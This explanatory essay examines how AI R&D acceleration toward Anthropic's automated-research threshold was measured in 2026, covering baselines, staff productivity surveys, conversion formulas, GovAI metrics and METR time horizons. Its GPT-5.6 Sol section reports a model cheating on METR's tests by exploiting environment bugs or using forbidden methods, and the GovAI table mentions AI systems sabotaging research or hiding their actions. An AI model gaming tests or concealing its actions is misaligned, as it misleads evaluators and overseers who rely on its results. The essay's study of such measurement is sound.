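In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which he thinks rules out a single step.

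### Which years count as normal?

Calling a pace "faster" requires a period to compare it with, even if the pace is measured perfectly. Todd notes that Epoch dates a faster trend from early 2024. Epoch estimates that its index has grown by some 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

Suppose a company's models now gain 15 points a year. Its managers could truthfully report that it is progressing 1.9 times as fast compared with the years before April 2024, or that it hasn't accelerated at all compared with the years since.

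The July 2026 wording of Anthropic's policy rules out the more alarming answer in most cases, which keeps a developer from mistaking an old acceleration for a new one. Progress has to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period without significant AI contributions, so the company would have to use 15 points a year as its baseline and could not report a doubling until its models gained 30 points a year.

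But the rule only works if the assessor knows when AI began to contribute significantly. Programmers already had AI coding assistants in 2024. An assessor who thinks those assistants made a significant difference has to exclude the fast years from the baseline, which brings it back down to 8 and puts the company close to the threshold. The earlier someone thinks AI's help began to matter, the sooner they will conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

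Updating the baseline every year would create the opposite problem. Suppose a company's models gain 14, 18, 23 and 30 points in four successive years. The pace more than doubles over the period, but no year is more than about 30% faster than the one before, so a company that always compared itself with the previous year would never report a doubling.

METR avoided this problem by fixing its baseline. After examining Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi, METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

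METR's baseline falls almost entirely within Epoch's fast period, so this acceleration comes on top of the one in 2024. If Anthropic had sped up in 2024 as much as the field did, its recent pace would be about 3.6 times its pace before then.

### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly caused much of it, rather than just more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. To judge this, an assessor can check whether the other inputs grew faster than usual, trace the advances to the people or systems that made them, or estimate how much AI helps each researcher and work out how that should affect overall progress.

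Computing power was an obvious possible explanation for the faster progress seen with Mythos Preview. Todd observed that the model cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier ones, which suggested that it was about five times as large. An unusually large model brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't increase model size that much every few months. Todd considered this one of the two most likely explanations, along with chance or catching up after falling behind. He thought it less likely that the model had acquired general skills that would keep its progress accelerating, or that AI had made the researchers much faster.

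Opus 4.7 came out just after Mythos Preview but stayed on the earlier trend line. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was bigger. That argument became somewhat weaker in July, when Opus 5 caught up with the Mythos models. Unless the Opus models had also become much larger, something other than size was now producing the same scores.

Anthropic gave four reasons in April for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling. The most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic admits that it can substantiate this evidence least in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, although it gave external reviewers more information. Interviews are good evidence of who had an idea but weaker evidence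 of how many more experiments the team ran because AI had written the code.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic notes that this check was biased because it investigated only claims of success, so it would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed.

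The third reason was the gap between productivity and progress. Staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast. Greenblatt agrees there is a gap but disputes its size.

The remaining argument is that earlier models helped to build Mythos Preview, so any acceleration up to its release would be due to them. Mythos Preview's own effect would show up only in later models. Anthropic wrote that, even if AI had caused the bend, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing".

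Greenblatt thinks this inference is backwards. If weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce an even larger one, so the bend would be a reason to worry more about Mythos Preview. He calls the error a minor to moderate flaw in the assessment.

He is right about what an assessor should conclude. Anthropic is right about which models could have caused the past acceleration, but it describes the threshold as forward-looking, and the best available guide to a new model's effect is what its weaker predecessors achieved. His objection only matters if AI contributed to the bend, though, and Anthropic's interviews suggested that it hadn't. The verdict on Mythos Preview therefore depended heavily on those interviews, which were the evidence outsiders were least able to check.

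By October the evidence about what caused the acceleration had changed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and concluded that most of the acceleration was due to AI, with AI's share increasing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

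When the baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, "most of it" is consistent with a wide range of speedups, because nobody can observe that pace. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If AI accounts for six of the nine extra points, progress without it would be 13 points a year, and the actual pace is only about 1.5 times that. If AI accounts for all nine, the ratio is 1.9. If research has become harder, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 8 points a year, the ratio is 2.4.

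### Anthropic's verdicts from April to November 2026

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but held this view with "less confidence than for any prior model". It relied mainly on its staff's extensive use of the model rather than on the index. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones.

In July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either. It again relied mainly on the model's inability to replace researchers, but also reported that neither the index nor its internal measures showed a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The internal measures combine productivity estimates with data on how much of the research involves AI, and Anthropic publishes few of them for competitive reasons. They showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering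 work and less in deciding what to research. Anthropic also saw no sudden rise in staff use of AI when Opus 5 arrived. It would have expected one if the model had been a much better researcher than Mythos 5.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. Because that figure is a lower bound, it leaves open whether the pace has doubled. In early November, Anthropic had still not declared the threshold met, but it warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports.

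METR's findings came out at about the same time, and people interpreted them differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as one of the investigators, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

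A baseline 5% lower would have raised METR's central estimate from 1.9 to the threshold of 2.0. Anthropic's two estimates of its baseline in April, published nine days apart, had differed by about 13%.

In its declaration of 10 November, a day after its negative verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was now judging its pace by what future models were likely to add, which answers Greenblatt's objection. It did not claim to have measured a doubling, and it expressly did not rely on "what we have observed from current models".

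## Units of distance and the conversions between them

During 2026, Anthropic used several units to describe how close it was to automated research. It published the share of its code that Claude writes, how much more productive its staff felt, and how much faster its models were improving. It also gave investors a rough timeframe, with the word "imminently". Outside reviewers gave their views on how likely it was that the company had already crossed a threshold.

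Only the rate of improvement is in the same unit as the acceleration branch of Anthropic's threshold, and even a rate leaves out how capable the models already are, since weak models can improve as fast as strong ones. Converting any of the other figures into a pace of progress requires assumptions about how AI research works. Experts disagree about those assumptions enough that the same company could fall on either side of the threshold.

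### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. That people write only a fifth of the code doesn't necessarily mean that they work five times as fast.

That would follow if staff only wrote code, every line took the same effort, and Claude's lines required no human time. A hypothetical engineer used to spend 30% of her week writing code. Claude now writes 80% of that code, which saves her 24% of the week. She can do a week's work in 76% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.3×. If she spends half of the saved time instructing Claude and checking the result, the speed-up falls to about 1.1×.

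Amdahl's law is the computer science principle that the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once engineers produced more of it.

A share also depends on what goes into the total. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written by hand the fifth not credited to Claude, they would have written up to 1.6 times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Part of the explanation, given in a footnote, is that this fifth includes automatically generated code and that the system that assigns credit has gaps. Anthropic's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put Claude's share at 90% or more.

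Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would be very unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for four years, so the fixes did not save it four years of research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

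### Three meanings of "four times as productive"

People have argued most about the fourfold productivity gain in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic asked technical staff to compare working with the model to having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and 4× is roughly their geometric mean. (The geometric mean of 2× and 8× is 4×, while the ordinary average is 5×, so a few very high answers have less influence on it.)

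The card did not say how Anthropic had worded the question. Greenblatt objected that "productivity uplift" could mean at least three things, with very different implications:

- *Serial labor acceleration* compares AI with speed. Suppose the company gave up AI, but all its employees worked X times as fast at everything, including meetings. The acceleration is the X at which the company would be just as well off as it is now.
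- *Parallel labor acceleration* compares AI with hiring. The company gives up AI and gets X times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and knowledge.
- *Current-work acceleration* is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

A researcher might use AI to finish, in a 40-hour week, work that would have taken 160 hours by hand. Her current-work acceleration would be 4×. But most of that work might be extra charts and minor checks that she did only because AI made them quick, while the part that mattered would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, she would have skipped the extras and would need to work only 1.5 times as fast to achieve almost as much, so her serial labor acceleration would be about 1.5×.

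The parallel figure for the same benefit would be higher than 1.5×, because extra colleagues have to divide up the work, explain it to one another and wait for results. All of these figures also leave out the cost of the AI. An earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, deals with this by allowing the company to spend as much on computing power for AI assistance as it spends on salaries.

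Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5× than to 4×. If he came to believe the figure was 4×, his median forecast for an "automated coder" (roughly, an AI system that can take over an AI company's programming) would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

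In June, Anthropic gave more detail about what appears to be the same survey. It had polled 130 people from its research teams in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes some of the work that people do only because AI has made it easy, so the answers should be closer to serial labor acceleration than a plain comparison of last week's work would be. But respondents were still reporting their own output, not the company's.

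Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4×, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition. A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 supports this expectation. Experienced programmers in the trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* cites this kind of evidence as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff can answer such surveys accurately.

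In May, METR (2026) published a different survey, which asked how much AI had changed the value of people's work. Respondents estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Anthropic's staff reported a figure twice as high in March 2026, but the two surveys had different respondents and asked different questions, so neither result refutes the other.

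Surveys can also understate the boost from AI tools. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people get used to their tools and expect more from them before they call something a boost. Respondents may also stop thinking of a fully automated task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a perfect measurement of serial labor acceleration would not give the pace of progress. Greenblatt's conversion has two steps.

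Research needs people and it needs computing power for experiments. If a company had twice as much of both, Greenblatt assumes, its research would go twice as fast. If only the people speed up, research gains less. He writes this as:

research speed = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, the last term is 1. A labor speed-up of 4× then makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast.

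The second step allows for the third of progress that, on Greenblatt's split, comes from larger training runs. Faster researchers don't increase this part, so:

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

If research goes 2.15 times as fast, overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labor speed-up of about 5.3×.

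Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies all three exponents to his estimate of 1.55× and the survey's 4×.

| Exponent on labor speed-up | Overall progress if staff are 1.55× as fast | Overall progress if staff are 4× as fast | Labor speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.2× | 1.75× | 5.3× |
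| 0.7 | 1.2× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

The choice of exponent would determine whether the model had doubled the pace of progress if Anthropic's staff were four times as fast, but it would hardly matter if they were 1.55 times as fast. In the spring of 2026, finding out which speed-up was right was therefore more urgent than refining the exponent. It would also have been easier, since Anthropic could have asked its own staff a more careful question.

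The form of the equation is also uncertain. Greenblatt's version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, implies that faster researchers always help somewhat. Other functions make people and computing power harder to substitute for each other. In the extreme case, a lab with enough chips for ten experiments a week gains nothing from researchers who can design forty. Greenblatt thinks the Cobb-Douglas form is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about 30×.

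### Anthropic's tenfold claim

Anthropic's own conversion, in the system card, put the threshold much further away. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress by this route would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40×. Greenblatt's central figure is 5.3×, and he understands the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, to imply about 8×.

Anthropic attributes the gap between productivity and progress to the need for computing power and to diminishing returns to research effort. The size of the gap depends on Anthropic's "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output", a quantity much like Greenblatt's exponent, but the card gives no number for it.

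In Greenblatt's equations, a 40× labor speed-up doubles the pace of progress if the exponent is about 0.25, just below the range he considers plausible. If computing power accounts for half of progress, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, the exponent would be about 0.3. The claim requires researchers' speed to matter much less than Greenblatt thinks, but it is not absurd. With his preferred exponent, a 40× speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast, although this applies the formula outside the range he trusts.

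Some of the disagreement may be about time. Greenblatt calculates the speed of research at a given moment and sets diminishing returns aside. A company that speeds up its research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace would take more than reaching it briefly. Greenblatt also considers whether Anthropic meant something much looser, that progress will double at about when staff report a 40× uplift in a survey that mostly captures their impressions. He doesn't object to such a rule of thumb, but thinks Anthropic should say so if that's what it meant.

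In its June essay, Anthropic conceded that the real uplift was probably below 4× but did not give the elasticity. That number matters because, on Greenblatt's central assumptions, a true speed-up of 4× would need to grow by only a third to double the pace of progress, while on Anthropic's it would need to grow tenfold. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model, even informally, or let outsiders review it privately.

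METR found in October that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This counts against the more comfortable answer. If Anthropic's conversion was right, staff uplift must have risen several-fold in half a year. It seems more likely that the conversion was too optimistic, unless METR overestimated AI's contribution.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure of the share of work that AI does, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which it called a prototype. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each. Envisioning notes that the scale's creators consider the first version provisional and expect to revise its tasks and ratings.

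The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the most relevant levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

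Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so about two-thirds of all the work was at AL3 itself.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and says it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Those records may exaggerate AI's role, because an AI agent logs everything it does, while a researcher may solve a problem on the way home without recording it. A new version of the rating model might also assign different levels to the same records. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a sample and having each new version re-rate the records from February.

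The index behind the 25% figure doesn't measure speed, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Claude might take an hour or a week to finish a task it leads, and the rest of the research may or may not be held up until then.

The rise of at least 25 points in six months is also hard to extrapolate, because the headline figure counts only work that has passed the boundary between AL3 and AL4. At that pace, Claude would lead all of the work within about another 18 months. But if a lot of work was just below the boundary in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it past, and the remaining work is probably harder to automate.

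No value of the index corresponds to the threshold. If Claude led 100% of the work, humans would still be supervising all of it, so Anthropic would still need its researchers. But the pace of progress could double long before that point. METR argued in its review that progress could accelerate massively even if people still chose the overall direction of the research and AI systems carried out all of it. Conversely, a chip shortage could keep the pace below double even with the index at 100%. The index is more useful for showing where people are withdrawing from the work, which matters for oversight whether or not progress is accelerating.

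### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Chan (GovAI) and colleagues argue that no single measure tracks automation well. They propose 14 metrics and suggest reading them together. The table groups the metrics by how a company would collect them.

| Source | What the company would track | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; scores of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; misaligned behaviour in tests; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Test tasks have clearer goals and faster feedback than real research |
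| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role in decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Reviewers may miss defects, and AI systems may hide what they do |
| Company data | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI systems may take without approval | Budgets and strategy also change these figures |

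The fall in computing power needed to reach a given score comes closest to measuring progress. If a model can match last year's result with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. But this metric doesn't show why efficiency improved, and it can improve while the best achievable score stays the same.

Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers may stay level or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes each person more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need people. A company that relied on a drop in research staff to tell it that it was nearing a threshold about replacing researchers could therefore get very little warning.

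The metrics have no cut-offs, and several concern oversight rather than speed. Chan and colleagues would worry if AI systems took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work became more common. Because companies may be unwilling to publish some of the figures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. Anthropic has published a little of this information. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work.

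### Probabilities and dates

Closeness can also be reported as the probability that the threshold has been crossed. For example, METR's October range of 1.5 to 2.8 implies about a 40% chance that the index was rising at least twice as fast as before, if the range describes a distribution centred on 1.9 and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

But the threshold also requires that AI caused enough of the acceleration and that the trend is likely to lead to more acceleration. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that the first condition holds and, if it does, a 70% chance that the second does. The probability that the threshold has been crossed is then about 20%. Someone who heard only the 20% could not tell whether the assessor mainly doubted the measurement, the cause or the trend, though each doubt calls for different evidence. The figure also does not show how far past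 the threshold the company would be if it had crossed it.

Staff surveys have also produced rough probabilities. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had in its previous survey, but it did not do so this time.

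Calendar time is the most useful unit for planning, and signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must use it. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution and draw on outside forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

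A regulator can understand "between nine and eighteen months" more easily than a score on a capabilities index. These estimates are still hard to compare between companies, because each company sets its own tiers and a later date may only reflect a higher tier. To estimate a date, a company has to choose a measure, convert it into the threshold's unit and then forecast its growth.

A rough calculation shows how far the estimated date of a threshold can move with the choice of inputs. It assumes that progress doubles at Greenblatt's labor speed-up of 5.3×, and it treats survey answers as if they measured that speed-up. Respondents to METR's survey reported 2× for March 2026 and expected growth of 25% over the following year. At that rate, the speed-up would reach 5.3× in the summer of 2030. At the 54% growth they remembered from the previous year, it would do so in the summer of 2028. Starting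 from the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported moves the two dates to the summer of 2027 and November 2026.

November 2026 happens to be when Anthropic declared the threshold met, but the same method could have supported a date almost four years later. All four dates also assume steady growth, which a shortage of chips or data could interrupt. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck like this at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

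## Uncertainty that comes from the method

Threshold dates of November 2026 and summer 2030 are far apart mainly because they are based on different assumptions about starting points and growth rates. Surveying ten times as many people about their productivity would barely narrow the gap, because more answers to the same questions wouldn't show which assumptions were right.

Sampling error is the variation in a score that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. A developer that tests a model on 100 tasks could have picked 100 others, and the model might have done slightly better or worse on them. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the choice of tasks could plausibly have affected the score, and it narrows as the test gets larger. Method spread is the range of results that the same model gets under different defensible methods, and a larger test doesn't reduce it. If a model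 scores 72 when any one of three attempts may succeed and 49 when all three must, adding tasks will make both scores more precise but won't remove the gap between them.

The time horizon published by METR shows both kinds of uncertainty well, because METR publishes its formula and has tested many alternatives to it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, so the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it can't necessarily work alone for two hours.

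According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates, as it usually does for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the version it introduced in January.

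The model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, using software that gives it tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and each run counts as a success or a failure.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. It is the same S-shaped curve that underlies the capabilities indices, except that human working time now stands for difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

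Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at sixteen-hour tasks. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so 16 variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

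To get the confidence interval, the computer builds a new data set by drawing groups of similar tasks at random with replacement, so some groups come up more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each group and attempts within each task the same way, then fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it.

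These intervals account for the choice of tasks as well as luck in individual runs. They can make two models look harder to tell apart than they are, because both models attempted the same tasks, and an easier set would have raised both scores.

### What the interval leaves out

In March 2026, METR (2026) refitted its data with about a dozen curves. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2.

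Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes as a check, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record lowered the horizon because success on very easy tasks is almost certain under METR's curve. A few failures on those tasks make the whole curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

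METR also tried leaving out its public tasks, in case models had trained on them. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that a typical single timing could be off by a factor of three, and that correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although it couldn't rule out that there would be no reduction. When METR combined the correction with different curves and with or without the public tasks, it got eight usable estimates, from 5 hours 9 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. All eight are inside the original interval but well below the 12 hours on METR's chart. The published figure may therefore not lie in the middle of the range that different methods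 produce, and errors of method may not cancel out.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that horizons were 28–47% longer after accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores when it averages their times. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

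The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double across generations of models, changed much less, by under 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense, because an error that makes every horizon 2.3 times too long doesn't affect the doubling time, though an error that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

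METR's best-known critics object mainly to the kind of work in the test, which none of this changes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human testers are a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in that data, and that the length of task they complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

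METR agrees with part of this. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For a threshold about automated research, this variation could matter more than any choice of curve, because research requires a lot of judgement. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

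### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

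| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Drop the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair sample of its ability |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done the task honestly |

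The interval for the standard rule stops at 40 hours, so it excludes both other estimates. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5–40)" would reasonably think 71 hours was very unlikely, even though METR got that figure from the same test by treating the cheating differently.

Without cheating, the model would probably have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated and failed others, so the true figure should lie between the extremes. But even 11.3 hours isn't a firm minimum, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

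Dropping the suspect runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which a model can reach through a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and METR did not think Sol would enable fully automated AI research.

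Arguing from a long-term trend is reasonable when a threshold is far away, because a rough estimate of the model's ability is then enough. It is less reliable close to the threshold, because the trend can't show that a model has just departed from it. The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

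Later evidence supports METR's verdict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's November statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to meet even the High level for self-improvement, one step below Critical. The 270-hour figure also looks less plausible. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that METR's November update put recent models, including the more capable GPT-6 Astra, at tasks of about one working week. If Sol had legitimately completed tasks of nearly seven working weeks in June, its stronger successor should have done at least as well. The comparison is rough, though, because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by then.

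### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a developer had set a threshold at a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. The estimated time until a model reaches it is the number of doublings needed from the current horizon, multiplied by the doubling time. From 11.3 hours, the horizon has to grow about 15-fold, which takes 3.9 doublings.

The doubling time is also a matter of choice. METR calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. The table shows how many months after the June test the horizon would cross the threshold.

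| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 3.9 | 11 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 71 hours | 1.2 | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 270 hours | 0 | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |

With a four-month doubling time, the 5–40 hour interval puts the threshold 8 to 20 months away. A developer that reported this range would account for sampling error but leave out both the five-month estimate and the possibility that the model had already passed the threshold.

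Because growth is exponential, errors in the measured horizon have a fairly small effect on the projected date. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the crossing comes one doubling time later, so even ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves the date by only about five months when the horizon doubles every four months. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 moves the date by 14 months when starting from 11.3 hours, but by only about four months when starting from 71 hours. A developer far from its threshold should therefore worry most about the trend, while one close to it has more to gain from a better measurement of its current model.

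All of these dates also depend on extrapolation beyond the test. The set METR used for Sol had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody could have watched a model succeed or fail at a month-long task. A 167-hour horizon would have been read from the curve at a point far beyond the data.

### The edge of the task set

METR had already run into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. In May, METR added an early version of the model to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

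The usefulness of this lower bound depends on the threshold. If the threshold were a horizon of 12 hours, a lower bound of 16 hours would be enough to say the model had crossed it. If the threshold were 167 hours, the model would be at most 3.4 doublings away, or about 14 months at four months per doubling, but it could be much closer or already past the threshold.

A lower bound also makes it harder to compare models. The Decoder wrote that Mythos Preview was still ahead of Sol, which is plausible if cheating counts as failure. Under either of METR's other two ways of counting cheating, Sol's estimate is far above 16 hours, so Mythos Preview's estimate of "at least 16 hours" doesn't show which model is ahead.

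Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, and METR has started to add them. But to time a 100-hour task properly, METR would have to pay several people to each spend two and a half weeks on it. Otherwise it has to rely on estimates, which are noisier.

### The software around the model

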